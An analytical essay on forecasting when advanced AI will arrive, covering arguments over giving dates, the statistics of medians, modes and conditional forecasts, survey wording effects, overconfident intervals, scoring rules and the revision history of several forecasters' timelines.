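Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that people already know enough to act. They think the risk has been too high for years, so a new forecast shouldn't change what anyone does. They prefer plans that don't have to change every time a company releases a better model. They also think timelines lead people into bad decisions. For example, someone may abandon a project that would do most of its good in 2029 for a quicker but worse one, as if work done after the median date had no value.

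Others who share the campaigners' fears reply that most officials are not yet convinced and that careful forecasts have helped get governments' attention. The campaigners answer that forecasts encourage people to quibble about dates instead of facing the evidence.

The main argument for giving no date is sound for some actions but not all. A better forecast is useful only if it could change a decision. Suppose that informed estimates of the chance of dangerous AI by 2029 range from 10% to 60%. If a safeguard is worthwhile at any chance above 5%, everyone in that range should support building it, and further research into dates wouldn't help them decide. If a much more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 30%, the same people should disagree about it, and a better estimate could settle their disagreement.

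As with Colbourn's 10% date, the right threshold depends on how much harm people expect, so campaigners who fear a catastrophe can ignore small changes in timelines without being inconsistent. Their position still depends somewhat on the date, because few people would support stopping AI development today if they were sure the danger was a century away.

### If institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. The essay announces that they are founding a research organization, STABL, to study these bottlenecks. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which uses "normal" to include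 technologies that transform society.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think it will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics point out that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slow trials are an obstacle and ask how to reduce it, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations and rethinking how regulators work.

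On this view, knowing when AI will gain a capability does little to help people predict when its effects will arrive. Suppose AI could discover a certain drug in either 2028 or 2032, and testing takes ten years. Patients would get the drug in 2038 or 2042. If regulators found a safe way to cut testing to five years, patients would get it by 2037 even with the later discovery. A forecaster who spent years working out the discovery date would have been studying the less important of the two delays.

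Alexander is less sure that institutions will be slow. In *My AI Opinions*, he argues that AGI could manage its own adoption. Companies are often slow to adopt software because they need specialists to install and secure it. AGI could do that work itself, starting the day after a company signed a contract, and could also plan how to train the company's employees. He thinks this argument becomes decisive once AI is superintelligent. But he considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay, and it accounts for much of the probability he puts on a gap of more than three years.

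The argument from institutions is also weaker for dangers than for benefits. A new medicine helps nobody until doctors can prescribe it, but a terrorist can use a dangerous model without a regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to make society more resilient, so that dangerous capabilities do less damage. Building resilience also takes time, so anyone planning it has to consider how soon those capabilities might appear.

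They also pay attention to capability. They plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

### The probabilities left unstated

A plan based on triggers still needs a forecast. When Sarma and colleagues were writing, METR estimated a leading model's time horizon at nearly five hours, and time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If "multiweek" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, time horizons had to double about four more times to reach their software trigger. That would take about 28 months at the seven-month rate, or 16 months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using by April.

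Planners must also estimate how much time they will have after the trigger. If new safeguards take 18 months to build, a trigger works only if the danger comes more than 18 months after it. A planner who thinks there is a 60% chance of that accepts a 40% chance of being too late. An earlier trigger would reduce the risk, but choosing one requires judging how fast AI is moving. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, AI could go from automating its own research to matching top experts in every cognitive field within months, and few legislatures could respond in that time. Sarma and colleagues accept that watching for evidence and then adjusting may be unrealistic if AGI comes very soon.

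Their advice on security depends on a date as well. They say that security policies should "assume the shorter of plausible timelines", but a planner can't follow this without deciding what counts as plausible. If the cut-off is a 10% chance, the planner will use the date Colbourn wants forecasters to publish. A 1% cut-off would give an earlier date.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his own refusal to give a date involves probabilities. He writes that people who plan and act implicitly treat some futures as more likely than others, but he rejects the idea that writing the numbers down makes them trustworthy. He advises anyone without inside knowledge to adopt a policy that needs no more than two years' warning. That advice is sensible only if the chance of AI arriving with so little warning is high enough to justify preparing for it.

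A reader's comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* shows how this can work without a date. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Suppose that each roll is a year and a 1 means AGI. The chance of AGI within the next two years is always

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

The expected date keeps moving back, so someone who waits for it to look close will prepare too late. But to decide whether to prepare at all, you still need to know that the chance in any given year is about 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 2,000.

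Rough odds are often enough for deciding on precautions. An estimate of "at least a one in ten chance within three years" would justify many of them, and it implies far less knowledge than a full probability curve. Stating it would also let other people challenge it. Yudkowsky reasonably worries that readers give a number more authority than it deserves, but when he keeps his odds private, readers have to guess them from what he does.

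None of these writers leads with a date, but they would probably give very different odds, and their plans would suit quite different timelines. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasting, including tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because they think better evidence will help planners see when to change course. Yudkowsky expects the evidence to remain disputed until it is too late. Kapoor and colleagues rely on society having time to reform its institutions while AI improves, so they must think a very sudden transformation is fairly unlikely, whereas Yudkowsky clearly thinks it is likely enough to plan around.

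## How the form of a forecast changes the apparent disagreement

Yudkowsky leaves readers to guess his odds. When a forecaster gives a date, readers still have to work out which figure from the forecaster's probability distribution it represents, which milestone it refers to and what it assumes. Each of these can move the date by years, so people with the same beliefs can seem to disagree, and naming the same year doesn't mean that two people agree.

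### Several dates from one belief

A log-normal distribution is a simple model of a right-skewed forecast. It puts a bell curve on the logarithm of the waiting time, so the forecast is symmetric in ratios. If the median is 10 years, a wait of less than 5 years is as likely as a wait of more than 20.

The distribution needs only two numbers, the median m and a measure of uncertainty σ (sigma). The other figures follow from them:

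mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

80% interval = m × e^(−1.28σ) to m × e^(1.28σ)

chance of arrival within t years = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The 1.28 is there because a tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the centre.

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster has a median of 10 years and a σ of 1.

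| Figure | Years away | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the 80% interval | 2.8 | Autumn 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.7 | Summer 2030 | 16% |
| Median | 10 | End of 2036 | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | 2043 | 69% |
| End of the 80% interval | 36 | End of 2062 | 90% |

She could truthfully tell one journalist that 2030 is the most likely year and another that her average date is 2043, without changing her view of AI. The first answer is weaker than it sounds, because she gives that year only about a 7% chance. Thezvi points out in *AI #194* that even a well-calibrated forecaster will see events come later than her median half the time. With this distribution, they would come later than her most likely year 84% of the time.

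The mode moves earlier as a forecaster becomes less certain, even if the median stays the same. With a median of 10 years, the mode is 7.8 years away (autumn 2034) when σ is 0.5, but about one year away (the end of 2027) when σ is 1.5. A newspaper that printed both modes would report a seven-year disagreement between two forecasters with the same median. The one with the earlier mode would sound more alarmed but would only be less certain, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 68 years instead of 5 to 19.

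Real forecasts are not exactly log-normal, and the model excludes the possibility that AI never arrives. But the gap between mode and median does occur in real forecasts. Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution for TED-AI peaked in 2028, while its median was December 2030.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the same event

In late November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Patel also gives their odds on a single event, that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029.

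| Comparison | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline dates | Superintelligence in 2027 | Full automation, median 2040 | 13 years |
| Same event before 2029 | Over 50% | About 20% | At least 30 percentage points |

The first row compares two milestones. Patel's summary doesn't define full automation, but if it includes physical work, it requires capable robots as well as capable AI. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. On that view, AI could surpass every human expert years before it replaced every worker.

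Erdil's older forecasts give some idea of how much the milestone matters. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he gave 2045 as his date for an AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does. His fellow guest, Tamay Besiroglu, had pointed out that the date depends on whether the AI must do everything or only most things. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5% as 2055–2060. It describes that as 30 to 35 years away, so he must have made both forecasts at about the same time. Changing the milestone therefore moved his date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the gap between the 2026 headlines.

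The same post reports that Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett gave a median of 2035–2040 for the same level of growth, about 20 years earlier than Erdil's. Both forecasts are medians for the same milestone, so converting them to another form would not remove the gap.

The headlines also differ in form. Erdil's date is a median, whereas Kokotajlo's is a year he "expects", with no probability attached. In the discussion itself, however, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and said it might come in 2028 or 2029 instead. A reader who sees only "2027" will miss that he puts nearly half of the probability on later years.

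Erdil's view sounds different in each form too. "A one in five chance within about two years" sounds like a warning, while "a median of 2040" sounds like reassurance, and he holds both views at once. They fit together if an early intelligence explosion would lead to full automation by 2040. The 20% of futures with such an explosion would then supply 20 of the 50 percentage points he needs by 2040, and the remaining futures would supply the other 30. The chance of full automation by 2040 without an early explosion would be

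(0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 37.5%.

So if 2029 begins without an explosion, his median should move later than 2040, even though nothing surprising has happened.

It is harder to say how many years apart the two men are on the event they both forecast. Suppose Kokotajlo gives exactly 50% by the end of 2028, so that date is his median. Erdil's 20% by the same date doesn't determine his median, which also depends on how far his forecast stretches into later years. If his forecast is log-normal, his median would be in late 2031 with a σ of 1, in 2034 with a σ of 1.5 and in 2038 with a σ of 2. The same 30-point gap could therefore mean a difference of three, five or nine years, depending on a spread that the headline figures leave out.

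Even the figures for the same event are less exact than they look. Erdil said a runaway improvement in AI software was "maybe" 10–20% likely over the next three years, up to November 2029. Patel took the upper end and applied it to the period before 2029, which is 11 months shorter. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, Erdil's answer implies only about 7–14% before 2029. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is then somewhat larger than it appears in the summary, though still much smaller than the difference between 2027 and 2040.

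Erdil and Kokotajlo still have a real disagreement about how likely AI is to greatly accelerate AI research. Both can picture AIs that do this research with a fixed stock of chips and data, using it more and more efficiently, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Erdil describes the extreme case as ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the evidence is too thin to make this likely soon. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not once AI research is fully automated, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. Tadepalli places the main dispute about superintelligence at nearly the same point, after AI research has been automated.

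Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities are not very different, and that either one is high enough to require a serious plan. That seems right for any precaution worth taking at a probability of 20%. They could still disagree about more drastic measures, such as pausing AI development, which Erdil thinks it is too early to do.

### Medians with an "if" attached

A conditional median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, assuming that something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for example, gave 2050 for AGI if it comes before 2100, and without that assumption the median is about 2057. If p is the chance that the assumption holds, then

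chance by a date = p × conditional chance by that date.

The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / p, where p is the probability that the condition holds. For the panel, p is 80%, so the conditional chance must reach 62.5%.

The correction grows quickly as p falls. With the same conditional dates, a 90% chance of AGI this century gives an unconditional median of about 2053, and a 70% chance gives about 2063. Below 50%, there is no median before 2100. An enthusiast who is certain of AGI and a sceptic who gives it a 40% chance could both say "2050, if it happens", and a table of conditional medians would list the same date for both.

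Conversely, if another survey reported an unconditional median of 2057, it would look seven years more cautious than the panel, even though its respondents believed much the same thing. Superforecasters on the panel gave a conditional median of 2047, also with an 80% chance before 2100. If their later dates are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is around 2054. The three-year gap between the two groups is then unchanged, because both gave the same 80% chance.

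A date taken straight from a model depends on the unstated assumption that the model is right. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland recalls that an older model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI slightly stronger than the automated coder. His own median was 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws he hadn't found. Halstead made a similar adjustment by cutting the current model's probabilities. One forecaster's model output and another's final judgment may differ only because the judgment includes such an adjustment.

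### Adding a lag

Many people estimate a date for superintelligence by adding the median time until AGI to the median time between AGI and superintelligence. As with the Metaculus figures, this usually gives a date that is too early. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2, 5 or 20 years, and superintelligence will follow 1, 3 or 30 years later. Each possibility is equally likely, and the lag doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The two medians add up to 8 years, but the median of the nine possible totals is 21 years.

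| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2 years | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| AGI in 5 years | 6 | 8 | 35 |
| AGI in 20 years | 21 | 23 | 50 |

The median time to AGI is 5 years and the median lag from AGI to superintelligence is 3, which add up to 8. But the median of the nine equally likely totals (3, 5, 6, 8, 21, 23, 32, 35 and 50 years) is 21. Only four of them are 8 years or less, so the chance of superintelligence within 8 years is 44%. The median total is higher than the sum of the medians because one long delay in either part is enough to make the total long.

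Means do add up, so the average wait for AGI (9 years) plus the average lag (11⅓ years) equals the average total (20⅓ years). However, forecasters rarely publish means.

The answer changes if the two parts are linked. If early AGI always brings the short lag and late AGI the long one, the only possible totals are 3, 8 and 50 years, and the median really is 8. If early AGI brings the long lag instead, the totals are 32, 8 and 21, and the median is 21 again. The link could run in either direction. Rapid progress in AI software would probably bring AGI early and also shorten the lag. But if AGI comes late, companies will have many more chips to run it on, which could also shorten the lag. Two forecasters could agree about when AGI will arrive and how long the lag will be, and still have medians for superintelligence 13 years apart because they disagree about the link.

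Modes cause similar trouble, and this matters for anyone who builds a scenario out of the most likely length of each step. Take three independent steps, each with a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. One year is the most likely length of every step, so the scenario lasts three years. The chance of that is

0.6³ ≈ 22%.

The most likely total is seven years, which has a 43% probability and consists of one slow step and two fast ones. A writer who assumed the most likely length for each step would have picked a date less than half that far away.

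Probabilities shrink along a chain as well. Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not, and that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow. If those phrases mean 55% and 70%, the chance of both is

0.55 × 0.7 ≈ 39%.

That is compatible with the over 50% chance he gives to an intelligence explosion before 2029, since automation might also come in 2028. But these two statements alone don't support the prediction that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027, although someone who heard "likely" twice could easily think they did.

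### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it considers this more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. The group's supplementary materials previously implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns caused by governments or other non-technical obstacles, though some of the authors had assumed they did not.

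This makes the group's record harder to interpret. The same update charts the authors' medians for AGI back to 2021, over a period when the assumption about regulation was unsettled. An author who had been allowing for regulation and then stopped would give an earlier date in August even if their view of the technology hadn't changed. The group's timelines became slightly shorter that month, but the published figures don't show whether the new assumption contributed.

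To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to add the chance of a slowdown. Let s be that chance, a the probability of TED-AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and b the probability with one. Then

overall chance = (1 − s) × a + s × b.

Suppose the chance of TED-AI is 50% without a slowdown, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November, and 10% with one. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown would then give TED-AI an overall chance of 38%, while someone who sees a 70% chance would give it 22%. They agree about what AI can do and how fast it could improve, and disagree only about politics, but comparing their unconditional forecasts would make this look like a dispute about technology.

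Other forecasters make similar assumptions but define them slightly differently. The AI Futures Project changed its own wording from "as fast as is technically feasible" in August to "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in November. A recession that cut spending on data centres would break the first condition but not the second, because nobody would have chosen it to slow AI down. Delaying one model by a month for safety tests would also break the first, but perhaps not the second. Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "absent any slowing down", as Patel puts it. Read literally, that condition excludes even the one-month delay.

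This condition is easy to lose in conversation. Patel introduced Kokotajlo to Erdil as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. He thought people would probably lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slowed down substantially.

A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the conditional forecast, because it wants to know what would happen if it did nothing. A researcher deciding whether to start a five-year project has no say over whether the government imposes a slowdown, so she needs the unconditional forecast. With the numbers above, the government should use 50%, while the researcher should use 38%, 22% or something else, depending on what she expects the government to do.

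## Whether experts' ranges can be trusted

Converting two forecasts to the same milestone and assumptions helps only if the original numbers reflect what the forecasters believe. In AI surveys they may not, because a small change in the question can shift the answer by decades. Even a forecaster who reports her beliefs exactly may give a range that is much too narrow.

### The same question asked two ways

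*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that randomly assigned AI researchers one of two questions about HLMI. Half were asked in how many years the chance that HLMI was feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either set of answers gives three points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both questions.

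The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance of arrival within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total 100%. They chose the curve that came closest to each person's answers, and averaged the curves of all 1,714 people who had answered.

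The people who gave dates reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. The split was random, so the two groups' real opinions are very unlikely to have differed that much.

This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the survey's overall date between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the familiar date of 2047. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), found a similar effect in every forecasting question. Müller and Bostrom asked only for dates, so their date of 2040 might well have been later if they had asked for probabilities.

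The fitted curve also adds information respondents never gave. Suppose someone answers 20%, 35% and 60% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 50 comes within about three percentage points of each answer, and it reaches 90% after about 115 years. But this person said nothing about the years after year 50, and may believe that if HLMI hasn't arrived by then, it never will. Every gamma curve approaches 100%, so the method can't represent that belief.

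### Every task, but not every job

A second wording effect is much larger. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 people about the "full automation of labor", meaning the automation of every occupation. Adamczewski combined this question with the one about HLMI. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but respondents did not answer that way in any of the three surveys.

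| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations". Some may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question said to ignore that.

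None of these explanations makes either date more trustworthy. Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 is a compromise between the two sets of answers, and nothing in the survey shows that the correct date lies between them. Surveying more people would not help either. The margin of error around the HLMI curve shrank in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. That margin measures how well the survey captured researchers' average answer to one question, and it does not include the 69-year difference between the answers to the two questions.

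### What the panel's 23% meant

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute's report, and later Gizmodo in late 2025, said the panel gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, but the panelists were not asked for that probability.

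titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters (LEAP is the panel's acronym). Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should predict is

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) ≈ 36%.

If she had the same opinion of her colleagues but answered 23%, she would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. The published figure is therefore consistent with a wide range of beliefs about AI.

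Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he misread it. Some of the 23% may therefore come from people who did give their probability of rapid progress, and nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about the panel's votes, which anyone can count, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, leaving a direct question about progress without an agreed answer. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error had no large effect on them. titotal accepts this but points out that few of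 the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one. titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability first, then for a prediction about the panel. That seems clearly better, though it would make the survey longer.

The institute's 2026 question about AGI has a milder form of the same problem. The institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, so the answers really are probabilities. But a panelist who expected AGI by 2045 and thought her colleagues would be slow to admit it should have given a date later than 2045.

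### Ranges that are too narrow

Even when a question is clear, people are bad at judging how wide their ranges should be. In the usual experiment, a researcher asks for facts that few people know exactly, such as the population of Spain. Participants give a range, from a low figure to a high one, that they are, say, 80% sure contains the answer. If they judge their own knowledge well, about 80% of their ranges should contain the right answer.

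Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that correct answers fell inside people's ranges far less often than their stated confidence implied. Random variation in the widths of the ranges explained part of the error, but the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. At that rate, a forecaster who gives an 80% interval spanning 20 years should have made it span 50.

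The form of the question also affected how often people's ranges contained the true answer. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes how Soll and Klayman asked some people for one 80% range and others for two separate figures, one they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high. The two figures also enclose an 80% range, so both methods should have captured the true answer equally often. In a comparison of this kind, reported in an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, the single range captured it 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. Asking for each end separately probably makes people think of more reasons why the answer could be extreme.

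Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) ran five experiments, reported in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*. After giving 90% ranges, people often estimated that those ranges had a 50% chance or less of containing the right answers, and the true hit rate was lower still. The ranges were also about equally wide whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. A person's 90% and 50% ranges may therefore be nearly the same, which would make the 90% range very overconfident and the 50% range much less so.

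Expertise improves ranges less than people expect. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half. On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Other students who guessed the results expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

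McKenzie and colleagues also give a reason to judge narrow ranges less harshly. Suppose one person values a house at $480,000–$520,000, another values it at $200,000–$800,000, and it sells for $525,000. Only the second range contains the sale price, but many people would prefer the first because it is much more informative. Forecasters may therefore give narrow ranges partly to be helpful. That is a fair excuse in conversation, but not when the forecaster has given the range a probability of 80% and an official is relying on it.

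It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI timelines. Most of the experiments used trivia questions, and AI forecasters already give ranges of decades. The large surveys also ask for separate points on a curve, which is closer to Soll and Klayman's better format than to a casual "five to ten years". A study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* used a more careful procedure, in which experts gave both limits and a best guess before rating their own confidence, and 68% of their 80% ranges contained the right answer.

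AI forecasters lack practice. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a great deal of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but someone who gives an 80% interval for superintelligence may never find out whether it was a good one.

### How to grade a distribution

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating exactly what they believe. The simplest proper rule is the Brier score,

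(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that an event is 30% likely and says so has an expected score of

(0.3 × 0.7²) + (0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.21.

If an expert says 10% to sound calm or 50% to sound worried, her expected score is 0.25 either way, so she has no reason to misstate her estimate.

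We can grade a whole distribution by applying the same rule at several dates and adding the results. The cautious forecaster below, from the illustration at the start, gives TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of 2034. The other forecaster is much more confident in 2029 and 2030.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2034 | By end of 2045 | Score if it arrives in 2030 | Score if it arrives in 2032 | Score if it arrives in 2040 |
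|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Confident | 5% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.79 |

The confident forecaster scores much better if TED-AI arrives in 2030 and much worse if it arrives later. The scoring rule rewards a narrow forecast that turns out right, so nobody can get a good score simply by making every range very wide.

A third person who says only "2030" has given none of the four probabilities, so a grader would have to invent them. Reading "2030" as a certainty would give her a score of 1 if TED-AI arrived in 2032, but she may not have meant that she was certain. The grader could instead count how many years off she was, which measures her accuracy but not whether her confidence was justified. She would also need to know in advance how errors are penalized. Her best answer is her median if the penalty is proportional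 to the error, and her mean if it is proportional to the square of the error. For a right-skewed forecast, the two can be years apart.

### The record on AI

Most old predictions of AI are too vague to score. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, and predictions that had already failed looked much like current ones. This is discouraging, but a date that stays 20 years away isn't always a mistake. If AI had a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, the expected wait would remain 20 years for as long as it hadn't arrived.

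Some forecasts from surveys of researchers can now be checked against outcomes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. In November 2026, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof came about 24 years before the survey's 50% date, though Alpöge's part in it makes the comparison a little unfair.

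A better test comes from a survey by the website AI Digest about what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of them fairly junior. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and 111 to 149 people gave a usable one on each question.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
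|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
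| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80% and far better than in the trivia experiments. (The OSWorld figure probably uses an earlier score of 66.3%.) But the 900 results aren't independent, because they cover only seven outcomes, and one surprise can make nearly everyone's range miss at once. This happened with revenue, which many forecasters had expected to grow two- or threefold but which grew almost fivefold. The people who chose to give ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

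The forecasters did worse on risk. Their median chances that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the forecasters' accuracy on test scores didn't carry over to these risk ratings.

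### Eight years of revisions

Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts for accuracy, but it is possible to check how steady they have been. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
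| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses based on the chance he gave human-level AI of arriving by 2040, which was 30% and later 40%, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. Even so, his median fell by about 40 years in under three years, and Lifland's fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025.

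A median that keeps moving earlier is a sign of repeated surprise, because the passing of time alone would move it later. Lifland said in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests. He also recalls that in 2021 he was correcting for what he believed was a lean towards short timelines among people who work on AI safety, and that correction now looks too large.

Was his 2021 distribution wrong, or only unlucky? He had given transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036. By the end of 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, so his chance of AGI by 2036 had passed 50%. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, today's figure must equal the average of the figures she expects to hold later. A probability of 10% can therefore rise to 50% in at most

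0.1 / 0.5 = 20%

of possible futures, since otherwise the average would be above 10%. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, Lifland's change of mind was something that should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster no more than about one time in five. His median did badly, but the width of his forecast makes the record much less embarrassing than "2060" alone would suggest.

During 2025, both men then moved their estimates to later dates, by more than the few months that had passed. Lifland attributes his first change, from 2031 to 2033, to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. They reversed most of that shift in 2026.

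### The surprise of November 2026

The group's August forecasts failed their first big test within three months. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in November that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold acceleration they then derived from METR's report. That acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had described through much of 2025 as too fast.

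Unlikely things do happen, and a group that makes many forecasts will sometimes see a one-in-25 event. But a surprise of this size should also reduce confidence in the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound and thought that, if it wasn't, an acceleration this large had a 40% chance. After learning of it, her confidence in the model should be

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 47%.

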